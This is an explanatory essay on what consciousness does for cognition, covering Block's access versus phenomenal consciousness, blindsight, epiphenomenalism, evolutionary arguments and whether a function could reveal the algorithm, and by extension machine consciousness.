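# What consciousness does for cognition, and whether its function could reveal the algorithm behind it

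## What is being asked when people ask what consciousness does?

Consciousness is subjective experience, such as seeing the blue of the sea, hearing gulls or being in pain. Much of what the brain does happens without it. A passenger standing on a moving bus constantly makes small corrections with her legs and trunk to stay upright, and notices hardly any of them. Working out how to cross the city when her usual line is out of service seems different. She pictures the streets, compares routes, and could explain afterwards why she chose the bridge rather than the tunnel. It is hard to imagine her doing all that without experiencing anything.

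Still, planning might come with experience even if the experience plays no part in the planning. Nobody has established whether consciousness contributes anything to cognition (perceiving, learning, remembering and deciding) or, if it does, what it contributes. Some researchers also want to know what consciousness is for because they think they could then work out which computation in the brain produces it. Some of them look to human learning for clues, because certain kinds of learning seem to fail when people are unaware of what they are learning.

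"Consciousness", "function" and "unaware" each have more than one meaning in this literature, and an argument can easily go wrong by switching meanings partway through. We need to clarify these terms before we can use any of that evidence.

### Experience and access

The best-known diagnosis of such a switch comes from the philosopher Ned Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*. He separated two things that go by the one name. Phenomenal consciousness is having experience, so that there is something it is like to be in the state. Block concedes that he cannot define it without going in a circle, and that all anyone can do is point at examples, such as the way a pain feels. Access consciousness is a state's availability for reasoning, report and the control of action. The passenger's belief that the bridge is open is access-conscious because she can reason from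 it, act on it and tell somebody. (Block gives the telling the least weight, since he wants to leave room for chimpanzees.)

In ordinary life, having an experience and having access to it nearly always occur together. Block tries to separate them with an example in which you are deep in conversation and suddenly realise, at noon, that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside for some time. On his reading, you experienced the noise all along but gained access to that experience only at noon.

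The distinction matters because of a condition that people often cite as proof that consciousness has a function. Blindsight is above-chance responding to stimuli that a patient with damaged visual cortex denies seeing. The damage leaves a blind region in the patient's field of view. If an experimenter flashes a line there and asks what the patient saw, the patient answers "nothing". Yet some of these patients, when the experimenter presses them to guess, guess reliably whether the line was vertical or horizontal, and some can shape a hand correctly to grasp an object they say they cannot see. What they don't do is use the information unprompted. In a much-repeated example, a thirsty patient would not reach for a glass of water in the blind region. (Block allows this some poetic licence, since such patients probably can't make out a glass there at all.)

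So the information is in the brain, but the patient is not conscious of it and can't put it to rational use. Block objects to concluding from this that consciousness functions to make information available for use, because the patient lacks both experience and access. By definition, someone without access to a piece of information cannot reason with it, and we learn nothing about experience from that. Block accepts that the loss of experience may cause the loss of access, as a hypothesis. He objects to treating the obvious usefulness of access as evidence that experience is useful, which nobody has shown.

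Block also describes a case of real separation, which he calls superblindsight. A patient learns to prompt himself, so that the knowledge of a line in his blind region simply pops into his thoughts, with no visual experience of it. As far as Block could tell, superblindsight does not exist. If experience did nothing, one might expect to find people who had lost it and kept the rest, so the absence of such cases suggests that experience does something. But this evidence is weak, because the same injury could destroy two separate things at once.

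Access is clearly useful, because a creature that can't act on what it perceives will not survive long. The usefulness of experience is much harder to see. *Introducing consciousness*, a free online course from the Open University, gives the example of a robot programmed to register damage when someone pokes it in the eye, pull its head back and say "ouch". The robot would do what pain makes people do, perhaps without feeling anything, so it is unclear what the feeling would add.

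### What an experiment can measure

Experimenters mostly study consciousness by asking people what they experienced. According to the encyclopedia article *Consciousness* (Sergent and de Vignemont, 2026), the ability to report a content is still the most straightforward test of whether it was conscious. It lets experimenters compare cases in which the stimulus is the same and only the person's report differs. But a report requires access, so an experiment that relies on reports measures access directly, and its results apply to experience only if we assume that access and experience occur together.

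That assumption is under dispute. In 1960, George Sperling briefly showed people three rows of four letters. When asked to name as many as they could, they named about four. But when the pitch of a tone played just after the letters vanished indicated which row to name, they could report the letters in that row. They hadn't known in advance which row it would be, so for a moment they must have held more letters than they could normally report. Block takes this as a sign that people experience more than they have access to. Sergent and de Vignemont mention another possibility, that a tone can change what a person consciously sees even after the letters have gone.

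Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, suggest that their field has studied access more than experience partly because access is easier to study. They add that it has put more effort into studying what people can do without awareness than what people do because of it. When researchers describe participants in a learning experiment as unaware, this nearly always means that the participants could not report something, or could not pick it out in a test. Concluding that they had no experience of it requires a further inference.

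### Being awake and being conscious of something

People also use "conscious" to describe a person's overall state. Someone under deep anaesthesia isn't conscious at all, while someone wide awake is conscious but can still miss a word that flashes up on a screen. Cleeremans and colleagues use "level of consciousness" for the difference between being anaesthetised and being awake, and "contents of consciousness" for what a person is conscious of, such as the word on the screen if they notice it.

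In *How to think about the functions of consciousness*, Shepherd and Bayne ask three separate questions: what difference it makes to an organism to be conscious at all, what difference it makes to be lightly sedated or dreaming, and what difference a particular experience makes, such as hearing a violin. There is no reason to expect one answer to cover all three. Shepherd and Bayne also expect different answers for pain, vision and thought.

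Most of the learning experiments test whether people can learn from a particular thing, such as a picture, without being conscious of it. The participants are awake, have followed the instructions, and are conscious of the room and of how they feel. If one of them learns something from a picture she could not consciously see, that doesn't show whether a creature with no experience at all could have learned it.

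### Two senses of "function"

The heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Most people would say that only the pumping is its function, and philosophers have explained the difference in two ways.

One explanation concerns how the whole system works now. *Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975) compares the system to an assembly line, which can produce a car because each worker can do a particular task and the tasks happen in a certain order. A worker can do other things too, such as whistle, but his function on the line is whatever we have to mention to explain how the line produces cars. Relative to an explanation of what the whole system can do, a part's causal-role function is whatever it can do that a good explanation relies on. The heart has the function of pumping because we have to mention its pumping, but not its thumping, to explain how the body moves food and oxygen around. Cummins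 accepts that thumping would also be a function of the heart if some psychological capacity turned out to depend on it.

The other explanation is historical. The philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of a thing is Z when the thing is there because it does Z, and Z results from its being there. In living things, this happens through natural selection. Animals whose kidneys filtered toxins well left more offspring, which is part of why animals have kidneys today. A trait's selected function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it.

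A trait can have a causal-role function without having the matching selected function. Most literate adults have a patch of cortex on the underside of the brain's left hemisphere that responds to written words, and people with damage there often can no longer read fluently. Any explanation of how people read will therefore include this patch. But writing is only about five thousand years old, and until recently few people could read, so natural selection did not put the patch there for reading. It must have done something else before people used it to read.

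The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has resisted attempts to merge the two conceptions, and keeping them separate is useful when discussing consciousness. Even if experience helps the bus passenger plan her route, it might have evolved for some other purpose, or as a side effect of something useful, and taken on planning later. Shepherd and Bayne think this kind of reuse has probably happened in the evolution of the human brain, and that an organism could have many traits with important causal roles but no selected function. Experiments on living people can uncover a causal role, but establishing a selected function requires evidence about ancestors, which is scarce. Shepherd and Bayne quote a textbook by Susan Blackmore in which the proposed dates for the origin of consciousness range from billions of years ago to a few thousand. It is easier to infer a causal role from a selected function.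 *How to Live in the Moment* (2025), a paper on evolutionary research into consciousness, makes clear that if natural selection favoured consciousness for its effects, then it must have had effects.

### Task, algorithm and hardware

Knowing what something does is also different from knowing how it does it. The vision scientist David Marr illustrated this in his 1982 book *Vision* with a cash register. The top level of description is the task, which covers what the machine computes and why. The register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the total doesn't depend on the order of the goods or on splitting them into two piles, and returning an item cancels its price. Together, these rules pick out addition. The next level is the algorithm, the step-by-step procedure, along with the way the machine represents the numbers. A cash register typically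 adds the rightmost digits first and carries when the sum goes over nine. The lowest level is the hardware. The same procedure can run on different hardware, as when a child follows it with a pencil.

Marr thought the three levels constrain one another only loosely, because a task can usually be done by several algorithms, and the same algorithm can run on very different hardware. He had learned this from his own work with Tomaso Poggio. They devised a procedure for matching the images from the two eyes, and when evidence about human perception persuaded them that the brain uses a different one, they did not have to change their account of the task.

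"Consciousness is for planning" describes a task, not the procedure that carries it out. Many procedures can find a route across a city, and a satellite navigation system presumably uses a different one from its passenger. Anyone who hopes to infer the algorithm behind consciousness from its function therefore needs some way to work out which of the possible procedures is used.

### The vocabulary of the learning experiments

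Much of the evidence comes from conditioning, which is learning which events go together. In classical conditioning, a signal comes before an event that matters to the learner, and the event arrives whatever the learner does. In a standard version for people, a tone comes before a puff of air to the eye. At first the person blinks only at the puff, but after enough pairings she begins to blink at the tone.

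The timing matters. In delay conditioning, the signal overlaps with the event it predicts, so the tone is still sounding when the puff arrives. In trace conditioning, a gap separates the signal from the event, so there is a short silence between the tone and the puff. The name refers to the trace of the tone that the nervous system has to hold on to during the silence to connect the two.

Instrumental conditioning is learning which actions bring reward or punishment. For example, someone might try two buttons and come to prefer the one that brings a reward more often.

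To test whether people can learn any of this without awareness, experimenters most often use masking, which makes a brief stimulus invisible by showing another just before or after it. A picture might appear for a few hundredths of a second, followed immediately by a jumble of shapes, and viewers report seeing only the jumble. Masking produces something a little like blindsight in healthy people, who deny having seen a stimulus that reached their brain.

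Much of the later argument depends on what exactly the person is unaware of. Stimulus awareness is consciously perceiving a particular stimulus. Contingency awareness is knowing that one event predicts another. Someone in an eyeblink experiment can hear every tone clearly and still not know at the end that the tones predicted the air puffs. She has stimulus awareness but lacks contingency awareness. If the tone were replaced with a masked picture, she would lack stimulus awareness and most likely contingency awareness too, since it is hard to notice that an event follows a picture one has never seen.

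If both people learn, the one who heard the tones has shown that a person can acquire the response without knowing the rule. She has not shown that consciously hearing the tones was unnecessary, because she did hear them. Only the experiment with the masked picture tests that. Shepherd and Bayne find the same ambiguity in the general question "can this be done unconsciously?", which might be about a creature with no consciousness at all, someone who doesn't realise that she is doing the thing, or someone who is not conscious of the stimulus. A headline about "unconscious learning" could refer to any of the three.

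### Why the answer matters, and how far off it is

An octopus cannot tell us whether it is conscious. But if some kind of learning in humans turned out to depend on consciousness, finding the same kind of learning in an octopus would be a reason, though not a conclusive one, to think the octopus conscious. It is also hard to explain why consciousness evolved without some idea of what it does. Cleeremans and colleagues think a test for consciousness would be particularly important to society, and they have in mind candidates such as infants, unresponsive patients, animals, brain tissue grown in the laboratory and AI systems.

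The inference can easily go wrong with machines. Cleeremans and colleagues point out that AI systems now carry out complicated functions without experience, as far as anyone can tell, and they doubt that the language model GPT-5 experiences anything when it holds a conversation. An ability that depends on consciousness in people may not depend on it in a system with a different design. Shepherd and Bayne reject the assumption that consciousness must do the same job in every kind of system, which is also a reason for caution about the octopus.

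Recent reviews do not suggest that an answer is close. In June 2026, Sergent and de Vignemont wrote that whether phenomenal consciousness has any function, and if so which, is still one of the main mysteries. In November 2025, a journal devoted a special issue to the evolutionary side of the problem, with contributions from 28 scholars. Its editors, Fitch, Allen and Roskies, wrote in their introduction, *The evolutionary functions of consciousness* (2025), that consciousness studies had not yet fully engaged with the question.

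Cleeremans and colleagues cite a survey that found more than 200 approaches to explaining consciousness. They also cite a review of the experiments on the leading theories, in which only 15% of the experiments challenged a theory and only 7% tested more than one at a time. Most theories try to explain how consciousness arises and address its purpose later, if at all. *What is consciousness and what it is for* (2025) collects proposals that consciousness brings information together, that feelings help people weigh their options, and that consciousness helps with tasks that are new or require flexibility. The paper adds that many existing proposals leave out the phenomenal side of consciousness. Block made the same complaint thirty years earlier. These proposals may still be good accounts of what access is for.

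Consciousness may not have just one function. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux (2025), in *What the functions of consciousness are depends on what one thinks consciousness is*, divides human consciousness into three kinds and considers what each might be for. Others doubt that it has any function. *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* (2025) proposes studying consciousness the way biologists study animal behaviour. It acknowledges that there is no definitive answer, but adopts the working hypothesis that consciousness plays a role in adaptive behaviour, because this at least yields testable predictions.

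## Does consciousness do anything at all?

Looking for the function of consciousness assumes that it has one. Seth (2008), in *Functions of Consciousness*, quotes the Victorian biologist Thomas Huxley, who compared consciousness in animals to the steam whistle on a locomotive. The engine makes the whistle blow, but the whistle does nothing to move the train. Philosophers call this view epiphenomenalism. It holds that the brain causes experiences, but experiences have no effect on the brain or the body. If it is true of people too, then when you take an aspirin for a headache, something in your brain causes both the pain and the action, and the pain itself has no effect on what you do.

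Most people find it very hard to believe that consciousness does nothing, and the arguments for this view often show only that something could do a task without consciousness. That leaves open whether consciousness plays a part when a person does the task.

### Could something unconscious do everything we do?

Flanagan and Polger (1995), in *Zombies and the Function of Consciousness*, defend a thesis called conscious inessentialism. It holds that for any intelligent activity, even one that we do consciously, something could in principle do it without consciousness. The usual illustration is the philosopher's zombie, which behaves just as we do and experiences nothing. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* defines a stricter kind, which is also physically identical to us. Inessentialism needs only the kind that behaves like us, and its insides could be quite different.)

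Flanagan and Polger ask why several proposed functions of consciousness require experience. One proposal is that pain helps us learn what to avoid. But a heat sensor connected to the right muscles could pull a hand off a stove, and a system that remembered what had set off the sensor could avoid stoves in future, without either feeling pain. Another proposal is that consciousness gives the brain's control centre only the most important information. That might explain why the brain selects information, but not why anyone experiences what it selects. Male luna moths fly miles towards the scent of a female, and it is unclear what experiencing the smell would add to detecting the chemical. Flanagan and Polger looked "far and wide" for a credible account of why consciousness evolved and found none.

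The philosopher Todd Moody argued that the way zombies talk would eventually reveal that they aren't conscious. On a planet where nobody had ever been conscious, nobody would invent a word like "dream", because there would be nothing for it to describe. Flanagan and Polger answer with a story in which zombies recharge at night, their speech centres sometimes stay active, and in the morning they recite the results and call them dreams. This could happen, though Flanagan and Polger admit that it is wildly unlikely. The simplest explanation of why we talk about our experiences is that we have them and that having them affects what we say.

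But even if inessentialism is true, it doesn't follow that consciousness does nothing in us. The heart has the causal-role function of circulating blood, even though engineers can build a pump that does the same. Block's short 1991 reply, *Evidence against epiphenomenalism*, made the point with imaginary blood vessels that squeeze the blood along by themselves, and with business degrees, which make some people rich even though nobody needs one to get rich. Flanagan and Polger agree. They suspect that consciousness does help humans learn, and they describe their thought experiments as stories about how we might have worked.

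In *Is Consciousness a Spandrel?*, Robinson, Maley and Piccinini (2015) distinguish two claims. The strong claim is that no system could carry out certain mental processes without consciousness, and the weak claim is that organisms like us can't. If zombies are possible, they refute only the strong claim. Robinson and colleagues compare the weak claim to the claim that life on Earth can't copy itself without DNA, even though a machine might copy itself using something else.

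The opposite inference, that consciousness must contribute to a task if people can't do the task without it, also fails. Seth points out that a task might require a kind of brain activity that inevitably produces consciousness, without the consciousness contributing anything. So even if experiments proved that no human can learn a certain thing without awareness, an epiphenomenalist could accept the result without changing their view.

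### Does experience arrive too late?

The psychologist Max Velmans made a more empirical case in *Is Human Information Processing Conscious?* (1991). He went through perception, choice, memory, action and creativity, and argued that in each case the brain finishes the relevant work before we become conscious of the result.

In one experiment on listening to speech, people pressed a button when they heard a target word in a sentence. They took 273 milliseconds on average, although the words lasted about 370. If the press itself took 75 milliseconds, they must have recognised the word in about 200. Other experiments suggested that people don't become conscious of a stimulus until at least 200 milliseconds after it reaches the cortex. These figures are too close to show on their own that recognition comes before awareness, but Velmans gave other examples. People can react to a touch in about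 100 milliseconds, while awareness of a faint touch may take up to 500. And a reader who sees "permit" used as a verb and then as a noun stresses it correctly both times in her head, so she must have worked out the grammar before she "heard" the word, though she doesn't know how.

Velmans thinks the word "conscious" is misleading because we use it in three senses. We call a process conscious when we can observe it happening, when we experience its results, or when consciousness influences it. Planning a sentence is conscious in the second sense because we experience the sentence, but when we pause to find a word, we notice only some effort and then the word. On his account, focused attention carries out the processing, and experience is one of its outputs.

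This is a good argument that experiencing a word doesn't help us recognise it. The experience might still affect what we do next. When our bus passenger hears that the bridge is closed, the experience of hearing the words could make her change her route, even though her brain has already identified them. Velmans replies that the focused attention that produced the experience also produces these later effects, by storing the information and spreading it through the brain. That may be true, but testing this rival explanation would require cases of focused attention without consciousness, which Velmans admits are difficult to find.

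Velmans's best candidate is an experiment by Nissen and Bullemer. Lights appeared at four positions on a screen, following a repeating sequence of ten, and people pressed the matching keys. Patients with severe amnesia became faster, and slowed sharply when the order became random, yet none reported noticing a sequence. Healthy people who had to count tones at the same time didn't learn the sequence, which suggests that learning it takes attention. Block objected that the amnesic patients might have noticed the pattern and forgotten it. That can't be the whole explanation, because Velmans cites similar learning in healthy young adults. A more serious problem is that all these learners consciously saw the lights and were unaware only of the sequence.

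Block also argued that Velmans's survey counts against epiphenomenalism. He compared two models of the brain. In one, information from specialised systems, such as those that analyse speech, has to pass through experience before it reaches the executive system, which handles reasoning, report and deliberate action. In the other, the information goes straight to the executive system, and experience is a side branch with no effect on later processing. If the second model were right, we might expect some information to reach the executive system without being experienced. Velmans had searched a large literature for sophisticated unconscious processing and, in Block's view, had found no plausible case of this. But Block thought it would be "foolish" to suppose that the evidence gave much support to any theory.

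People often also cite an experiment by the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet as evidence that conscious intentions don't cause actions. Libet asked people to flex a hand whenever they felt like it and to note when they felt the urge. Brain activity leading up to the movement began about 350 milliseconds before the reported urge. Seth replies that this finding applies to one kind of action at most, and that the participants had consciously taken in the instructions beforehand. It is also unclear why unconscious causes would be a problem, since a conscious intention that has them could still cause an action.

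Velmans held that experiences have no place in a scientific description of the brain's processing, but that they do cause actions from the subject's own point of view. He thought a complete psychology needs both descriptions, so he wasn't simply an epiphenomenalist.

### No executive, but perhaps an input

Two later proposals start from much the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions. Halligan and Oakley (2021), in *Giving Up on Consciousness as the Ghost in the Machine*, argue that unconscious brain systems do everything that people credit to consciousness. In their model, an executive system selects some of the brain's outputs and assembles them into a running "personal narrative". Awareness accompanies this narrative passively and influences nothing, just as the redness of blood results from how blood carries oxygen and has no function of its own. People can tell one another parts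 of the narrative, which lets groups cooperate and build up shared knowledge. Halligan and Oakley attribute an evolutionary advantage to this communication, but not to awareness.

Much of their evidence comes from patients who respond to things they deny perceiving, and from people who wrongly feel that they willed an action. These cases are good reasons to distrust our impression of being in charge, but they don't show whether awareness contributes anything when it is present.

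Earl (2014), in *The biological function of consciousness*, agrees that consciousness has no executive role. He feels opposing impulses to keep reading and to get a coffee, then finds himself getting up without having experienced the process that decided. But he thinks consciousness still has a biological function, as information that an unconscious mechanism uses to make plans and decisions when automatic responses aren't enough.

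Earl's evidence includes an argument from William James. Things that harm us mostly feel bad, and things that are good for us mostly feel good. If feelings had no effects, burns could have felt pleasant without affecting our survival. Earl extends this argument to perception, which mostly matches our surroundings when we need it to. He also cites a blindsight patient who was told to name the opposite of a stimulus's position and could do so only when he consciously saw the stimulus.

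James's argument is a serious difficulty for anyone who thinks feelings are inert, since they have to explain the match in some other way. The rest of Earl's case depends on his claim that consciousness and certain neural structures can't exist without each other, so he takes evidence that the structures are useful as evidence that consciousness is too. Halligan and Oakley could accept that the information is useful but say that awareness merely accompanies it.

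### A by-product of something useful

Robinson and colleagues ask whether natural selection ever favoured consciousness. Selection acts on what organisms do, so it can't favour a conscious animal over an unconscious one that behaves identically and uses the same amount of energy. Perhaps selection favoured complex brains, and consciousness came with them. The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin called such by-products spandrels, after the spaces that arches leave beneath a dome. The blind spot in the eye is one: it exists because the optic nerve has to leave through the retina, not because it helps us see. Robinson and colleagues also allow that consciousness might be an accident that spread by chance, as they think eye colour did.

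Robinson and colleagues give three signs that a trait may be a by-product: it isn't so harmful that selection would have removed it, it has no obvious evolutionary benefit, and there is some idea of what it is a by-product of. Consciousness meets all three criteria, but only weakly. The lack of an agreed benefit may just reflect how little anyone knows, and "a sufficiently complex brain" is a vague idea of what produced it. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet understands how consciousness arises well enough to settle whether it is a by-product.

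Nichols and Grantham (2000), in *Adaptive Complexity and Phenomenal Consciousness*, argue the opposite because experience is complex. It combines sight, sound and the other senses into a unified whole, which takes many systems working together, and such complexity usually results from natural selection. Robinson and colleagues answer that the brain might combine the senses unconsciously and produce the experience afterwards. Researchers would need to compare species to decide between these histories. Mikhalevich (2025), in *Consciousness at sea*, counts the difficulty of gathering such data among the main obstacles to any evolutionary explanation.

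Consciousness could have a causal role now even if it began as a by-product. Similarly, one patch of the brain helps us read, although it was not selected for reading.

### What if consciousness is a brain process?

There is also a purely philosophical argument for epiphenomenalism, which Robinson and colleagues set out. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. If one thing is sufficient to cause an event, nothing separate from it is also a cause, except in odd cases such as a firing squad. So if experience is separate from the physical processes in the brain, it can't cause a muscle to move.

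Physicalists, who think that everything is physical, can avoid this by denying that experience is separate. If lightning is an electrical discharge and the discharge splits a tree, then lightning splits the tree. Likewise, if pain is a certain brain process, it has all the effects of that process. A zombie physically identical to a person would then be impossible, but an unconscious robot that behaved like a person might still be possible.

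This lets pain have effects, but it doesn't tell us whether the painfulness explains them. A red brick can break a window, but not because it is red. In *Phenomenality, conscious states, and consciousness inessentialism*, Akagi (2019) complains that researchers use "phenomenal consciousness" both for conscious states and for the property that makes them conscious, and so fail to separate what is true of those states because they are experienced from what is true of them for other reasons. The brain process that is pain also has a location, a rate of energy use and a pattern of firing. A physicalist can reply that the painfulness is one of these physical properties, perhaps the one that makes you pull your hand away. That would answer the objection, but nobody knows which property it is.

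### Is the evidence about access or experience?

Block's complaint about blindsight, that people credit experience with the usefulness of access, also applies to evidence from epilepsy. During some seizures, patients can go on driving or playing the piano but seem unable to make new plans or important decisions. Robinson and colleagues note that the seizure may disrupt experience and planning separately, so these cases don't show that planning requires experience. Even if the patients' loss of access explains why they can't plan, we still don't know what their loss of experience contributed.

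Critics have questioned how cleanly Block can separate experience from access. Blindsight patients get very little detail from the blind region, and this alone might explain why they don't use it. If a patient could describe the colour and lettering of a sign there, we would probably doubt her claim to experience nothing. *Blocking out the distinction between sensation and perception* (1995), a commentary published with Block's paper, objects that his idea of phenomenal consciousness is too broad and should cover only states with a sensory component. Neither objection shows that experience is useful, but the first suggests that rich access without experience may be harder to imagine than Block supposed. If neither can occur without the other, evidence about one is also evidence about the other.

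### What a search has to assume

Experiments on awareness compare cases where people report an experience with cases where they don't. The brain also differs between these cases, and nobody can take away only the experience while keeping the brain exactly the same. If people learn something when they are aware of it and fail when they aren't, the experience may have helped, or it may only have accompanied the process that did. Taking this result as evidence about the function of consciousness means assuming that experience is part of that process, or at least affects it, and that people's reports are a reasonable guide to what they experience.

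She doesn't have to assume that every possible learner needs consciousness, or that it evolved to help with learning. Seth recommends keeping both inessentialism and epiphenomenalism in mind as null hypotheses, the default positions that evidence has to overturn. The claim that people can do a particular task without awareness can serve as a null hypothesis, because repeated failures in well-designed experiments would count against it. It is much harder to see what would count against epiphenomenalism, since an epiphenomenalist expects the same behaviour as everybody else.

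## How could knowing the function reveal the algorithm?

If experience helps people with certain tasks, someone looking for the algorithm behind consciousness could ask which procedures can do those tasks, and which of those procedures the brain uses. This argument has five steps, each with its own assumption.

1. Find tasks that people can do only when they are conscious. This assumes that consciousness affects what people can do, and that experimenters can tell when someone was unaware.
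2. Work out what computational problem these tasks share. There might not be one, since consciousness could do several unrelated jobs.
3. List the procedures that solve the problem. The list has to include the brain's own procedure, which nobody may have thought of yet.
4. Use further evidence, such as speed and errors, to pick the procedure the brain runs. This works only if the candidates differ in ways that an experiment can detect.
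5. Conclude that this procedure realises consciousness. The assumption here is that running the procedure is what being conscious consists in, and that the two don't merely occur together.

Kanai, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Information generation as a functional basis of consciousness*, follow the early steps. They discuss a patient, DF, whose brain damage left her unable to recognise objects consciously. She couldn't say how a slot was tilted, but when she posted a letter through it she turned the letter to the right angle. If the experimenter turned off the light and made her wait a few seconds, she failed. They cite a later paper that takes a different view of this result. They suggest that posting the letter after a delay, planning, and learning across a gap in time all require the brain to represent something that isn't currently reaching the senses. They propose that the function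 of consciousness is to generate such representations.

But the same tasks have other things in common. For example, they all require short-term memory and flexible use of information. People who agreed on the list of tasks could still disagree about the problem that the tasks share.

### Two ways to sort a list

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) uses sorting as an example of a task that more than one procedure can do. Bubble sort goes through a list repeatedly, swapping neighbouring items that are in the wrong order. Merge sort splits the list into single items, merges these into sorted pairs, merges the pairs into sorted fours, and so on. Both produce the same sorted list, so nobody could tell from the result which one a computer had used.

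Timing can distinguish bubble sort from merge sort. With 1,000 items, bubble sort makes 999 comparisons on its first pass, which moves the largest item to the end. The next pass takes 998, and the total can reach 499,500. Merge sort takes ten rounds of merging, each with fewer than 1,000 comparisons, so it never needs more than about 10,000.

A single time measurement might still mislead, because a slow computer running merge sort could take as long as a fast one running bubble sort. Comparing times for lists of different lengths is safer. Going from 1,000 items to 2,000 roughly quadruples bubble sort's maximum work but only slightly more than doubles merge sort's, however fast the computer is.

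Interrupting the sort gives another clue. Bubble sort will have left the largest items in order at the end of the list, whereas merge sort will have left short sorted stretches throughout. Merge sort also usually needs spare memory for the lists it is building, so a memory shortage affects it more. It is easier to rule out bubble sort than to prove that the computer is using merge sort, because a computer that passed all the tests for merge sort might be running a similar procedure that nobody had considered.

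### A lever and some worthless food

Animals face a similar choice of procedures when deciding what to do. Suppose an animal learns to press a lever for food that is worth 10 to it.

An animal under model-free control chooses by the stored values of past actions, without predicting their consequences. For example, it might have stored a value of 10 for pressing a lever. An animal under model-based control chooses by predicting consequences with an internal model of the world. It has stored the fact that pressing the lever brings food and, separately, that the food is worth 10, and it combines them when it chooses. Both animals value pressing the lever at 10, so we could not tell which was which by watching them press it, no matter how many times they did.

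Now the experimenter makes the food worthless, perhaps by making the animal ill after it eats some, well away from the lever. When the lever comes back, the model-free animal still values pressing at 10, because it hasn't pressed since the food changed and so hasn't updated the stored number. The model-based animal predicts that pressing will bring food, which is now worth 0 to it, so it values pressing at 0.

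The difference is temporary. Suppose each press still delivers the worthless food and moves the model-free animal's stored value a tenth of the way towards 0. The value falls to 9, then to 8.1, and is below 1 after 22 presses. By then both animals have little reason to press, so the experimenter has to test them soon after the food loses its value.

An animal that stops pressing at once isn't relying on model-free values alone, but it might not be working through the consequences step by step either. Suppose that pressing the lever opens a door to a room with food in it. A learner could store only that pressing eventually leads to food, and it would still value the press at 0 as soon as the food became worthless. To distinguish this shortcut from working through the steps, the experimenter could keep the food valuable but remove it from the room, then put the animal directly into the room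 so that it finds nothing there. A learner that works through the steps would then predict an empty room and value the press at 0, while one that uses the shortcut would still predict food and value the press at 10.

If people could adjust to worthless food only when they were conscious of it, we would have a reason to connect consciousness with the procedures that give 0. We would still not know whether to connect it with working through the steps or with using the shortcut.

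### Narrowing the candidates

Human planning might leave similar traces. If our bus passenger imagines a route one stop at a time, she should take longer to judge a longer route, while looking up a stored value should take about the same time for any route. If she holds the imagined route in limited short-term memory, remembering a phone number at the same time should make her planning worse. If she imagines only the first few stops, she should miss problems near the end. As Kanai and colleagues point out, an agent with a model of the world can pursue a new goal without trial and error. Someone who learned the streets by commuting should be able to use that knowledge to find a hospital.

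But these measurements cover the whole task, and the brain probably does much of it unconsciously. Researchers could identify the procedure for planning a route and still not know which part of it is related to experience. It helps to compare how people use the same information when they are aware of it and when they aren't. Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness*, collected such experiments, looking for ones in which a weaker signal could not easily explain the difference.

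In one of these experiments, by Tsushima and colleagues, people had to pick out two digits from a stream of letters while dots moved in the background. When 5% of the dots moved in the same direction, too few for people to tell the direction, performance dropped sharply. When 20% did, people could tell the direction, but the dots no longer had a detectable effect on the task. Tsushima and colleagues think people suppressed the motion only when it was strong enough to perceive. Thorat and Chopra count this among the clearest evidence linking awareness to the control of attention, but they say such findings narrow down the underlying process but don't determine it.

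Attention schema theory, developed by the neuroscientist Michael Graziano, is an example of how someone might get from a function of consciousness to a mechanism. Controlling something complicated is easier with a model of it, so Graziano proposes that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention. He also proposes that people draw on this model when they say they are aware of something. The model leaves out the neurons that produce attention, which might be why awareness seems private and non-physical.

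Researchers have begun to test the first proposal with computer models. One model learned to represent attention when tracking it was useful. This supports the idea that such a representation helps with control, but not that it explains awareness. Thorat and Chopra point out that the theory doesn't yet explain why pain hurts or why objects seem to be simply there in front of us.

### From the procedure to consciousness

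*Inventing consciousness*, a 2026 forum post, states that if a task is impossible without consciousness, and some process performs the task, then that process is consciousness.

Even if people can't perform a task without consciousness, it doesn't follow that the process that performs the task is consciousness. Nobody can run a marathon without a heartbeat, but the leg movements that get the runner to the finish aren't a heartbeat. The post also considers a stronger premise, that performing the task is the same thing as being conscious, just as the contraction of heart muscle is the heartbeat. The conclusion then follows, but only because the premise already contains it. Showing that people fail at a task without awareness would not establish that premise.

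Suppose researchers find a procedure that runs whenever people report an experience and never runs otherwise. The procedure might cause the experience, the experience might start the procedure, or a strong signal from the senses might trigger both separately. Thorat and Chopra say of the findings they collected that awareness and better control of attention might likewise have a common source.

Interfering with the brain could partly test whether the procedure is necessary for experience. If researchers blocked the procedure and people went on describing their experiences normally, it would be hard to argue that it was necessary. But if people stopped describing their experiences, the procedure might be necessary only for reporting them.

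Scientists have identified other things by what they do. Biologists used the word "gene" for whatever passes traits from parents to offspring, and when they discovered that stretches of DNA do this, they could conclude that genes are made of DNA. The Open University course describes explanations of the mind that work the same way. They characterise a mental state by its role, then identify it with whatever brain state plays that role. This method suits access consciousness, which Block defines by its role. He doesn't define phenomenal consciousness that way, so even after finding the process that performs all the useful functions, we would need another reason to think it is the experience.

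One possible reason to connect a process with experience is that it explains details of experience that nobody used in choosing it. For example, people find red more similar to orange than to blue. If a process proposed only to explain planning also predicted such similarities, that would be better evidence of a connection with experience than its success at planning. This evidence still would not rule out epiphenomenalism.

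### Would the same algorithm make a machine conscious?

Even if a procedure realises consciousness in people, it might not do so in a computer. To conclude that it would, we have to assume computational functionalism, the view that running the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness. The Machine Consciousness Hypothesis, which *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (2025) attributes to Joscha Bach and his collaborators, is one version of this view.

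Campero and colleagues point out that "the right kind of computation" could mean either the right answers or the right way of reaching them. If the right answers were enough for consciousness, a table listing what a person would say in every possible situation would be conscious, and there would be no reason to look for the brain's algorithm. Inferring the algorithm from the function therefore only works if consciousness depends on how a system reaches its answers.

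Algorithms usually specify the order of their steps but not how long each step takes. Campero and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Derek Shiller, ask whether an experience would last a thousand years if someone paused the program in the middle of it and restarted it a thousand years later. Computational functionalists could avoid this question by making the timing part of the computation, but they would then have to find out how much the timing can vary.

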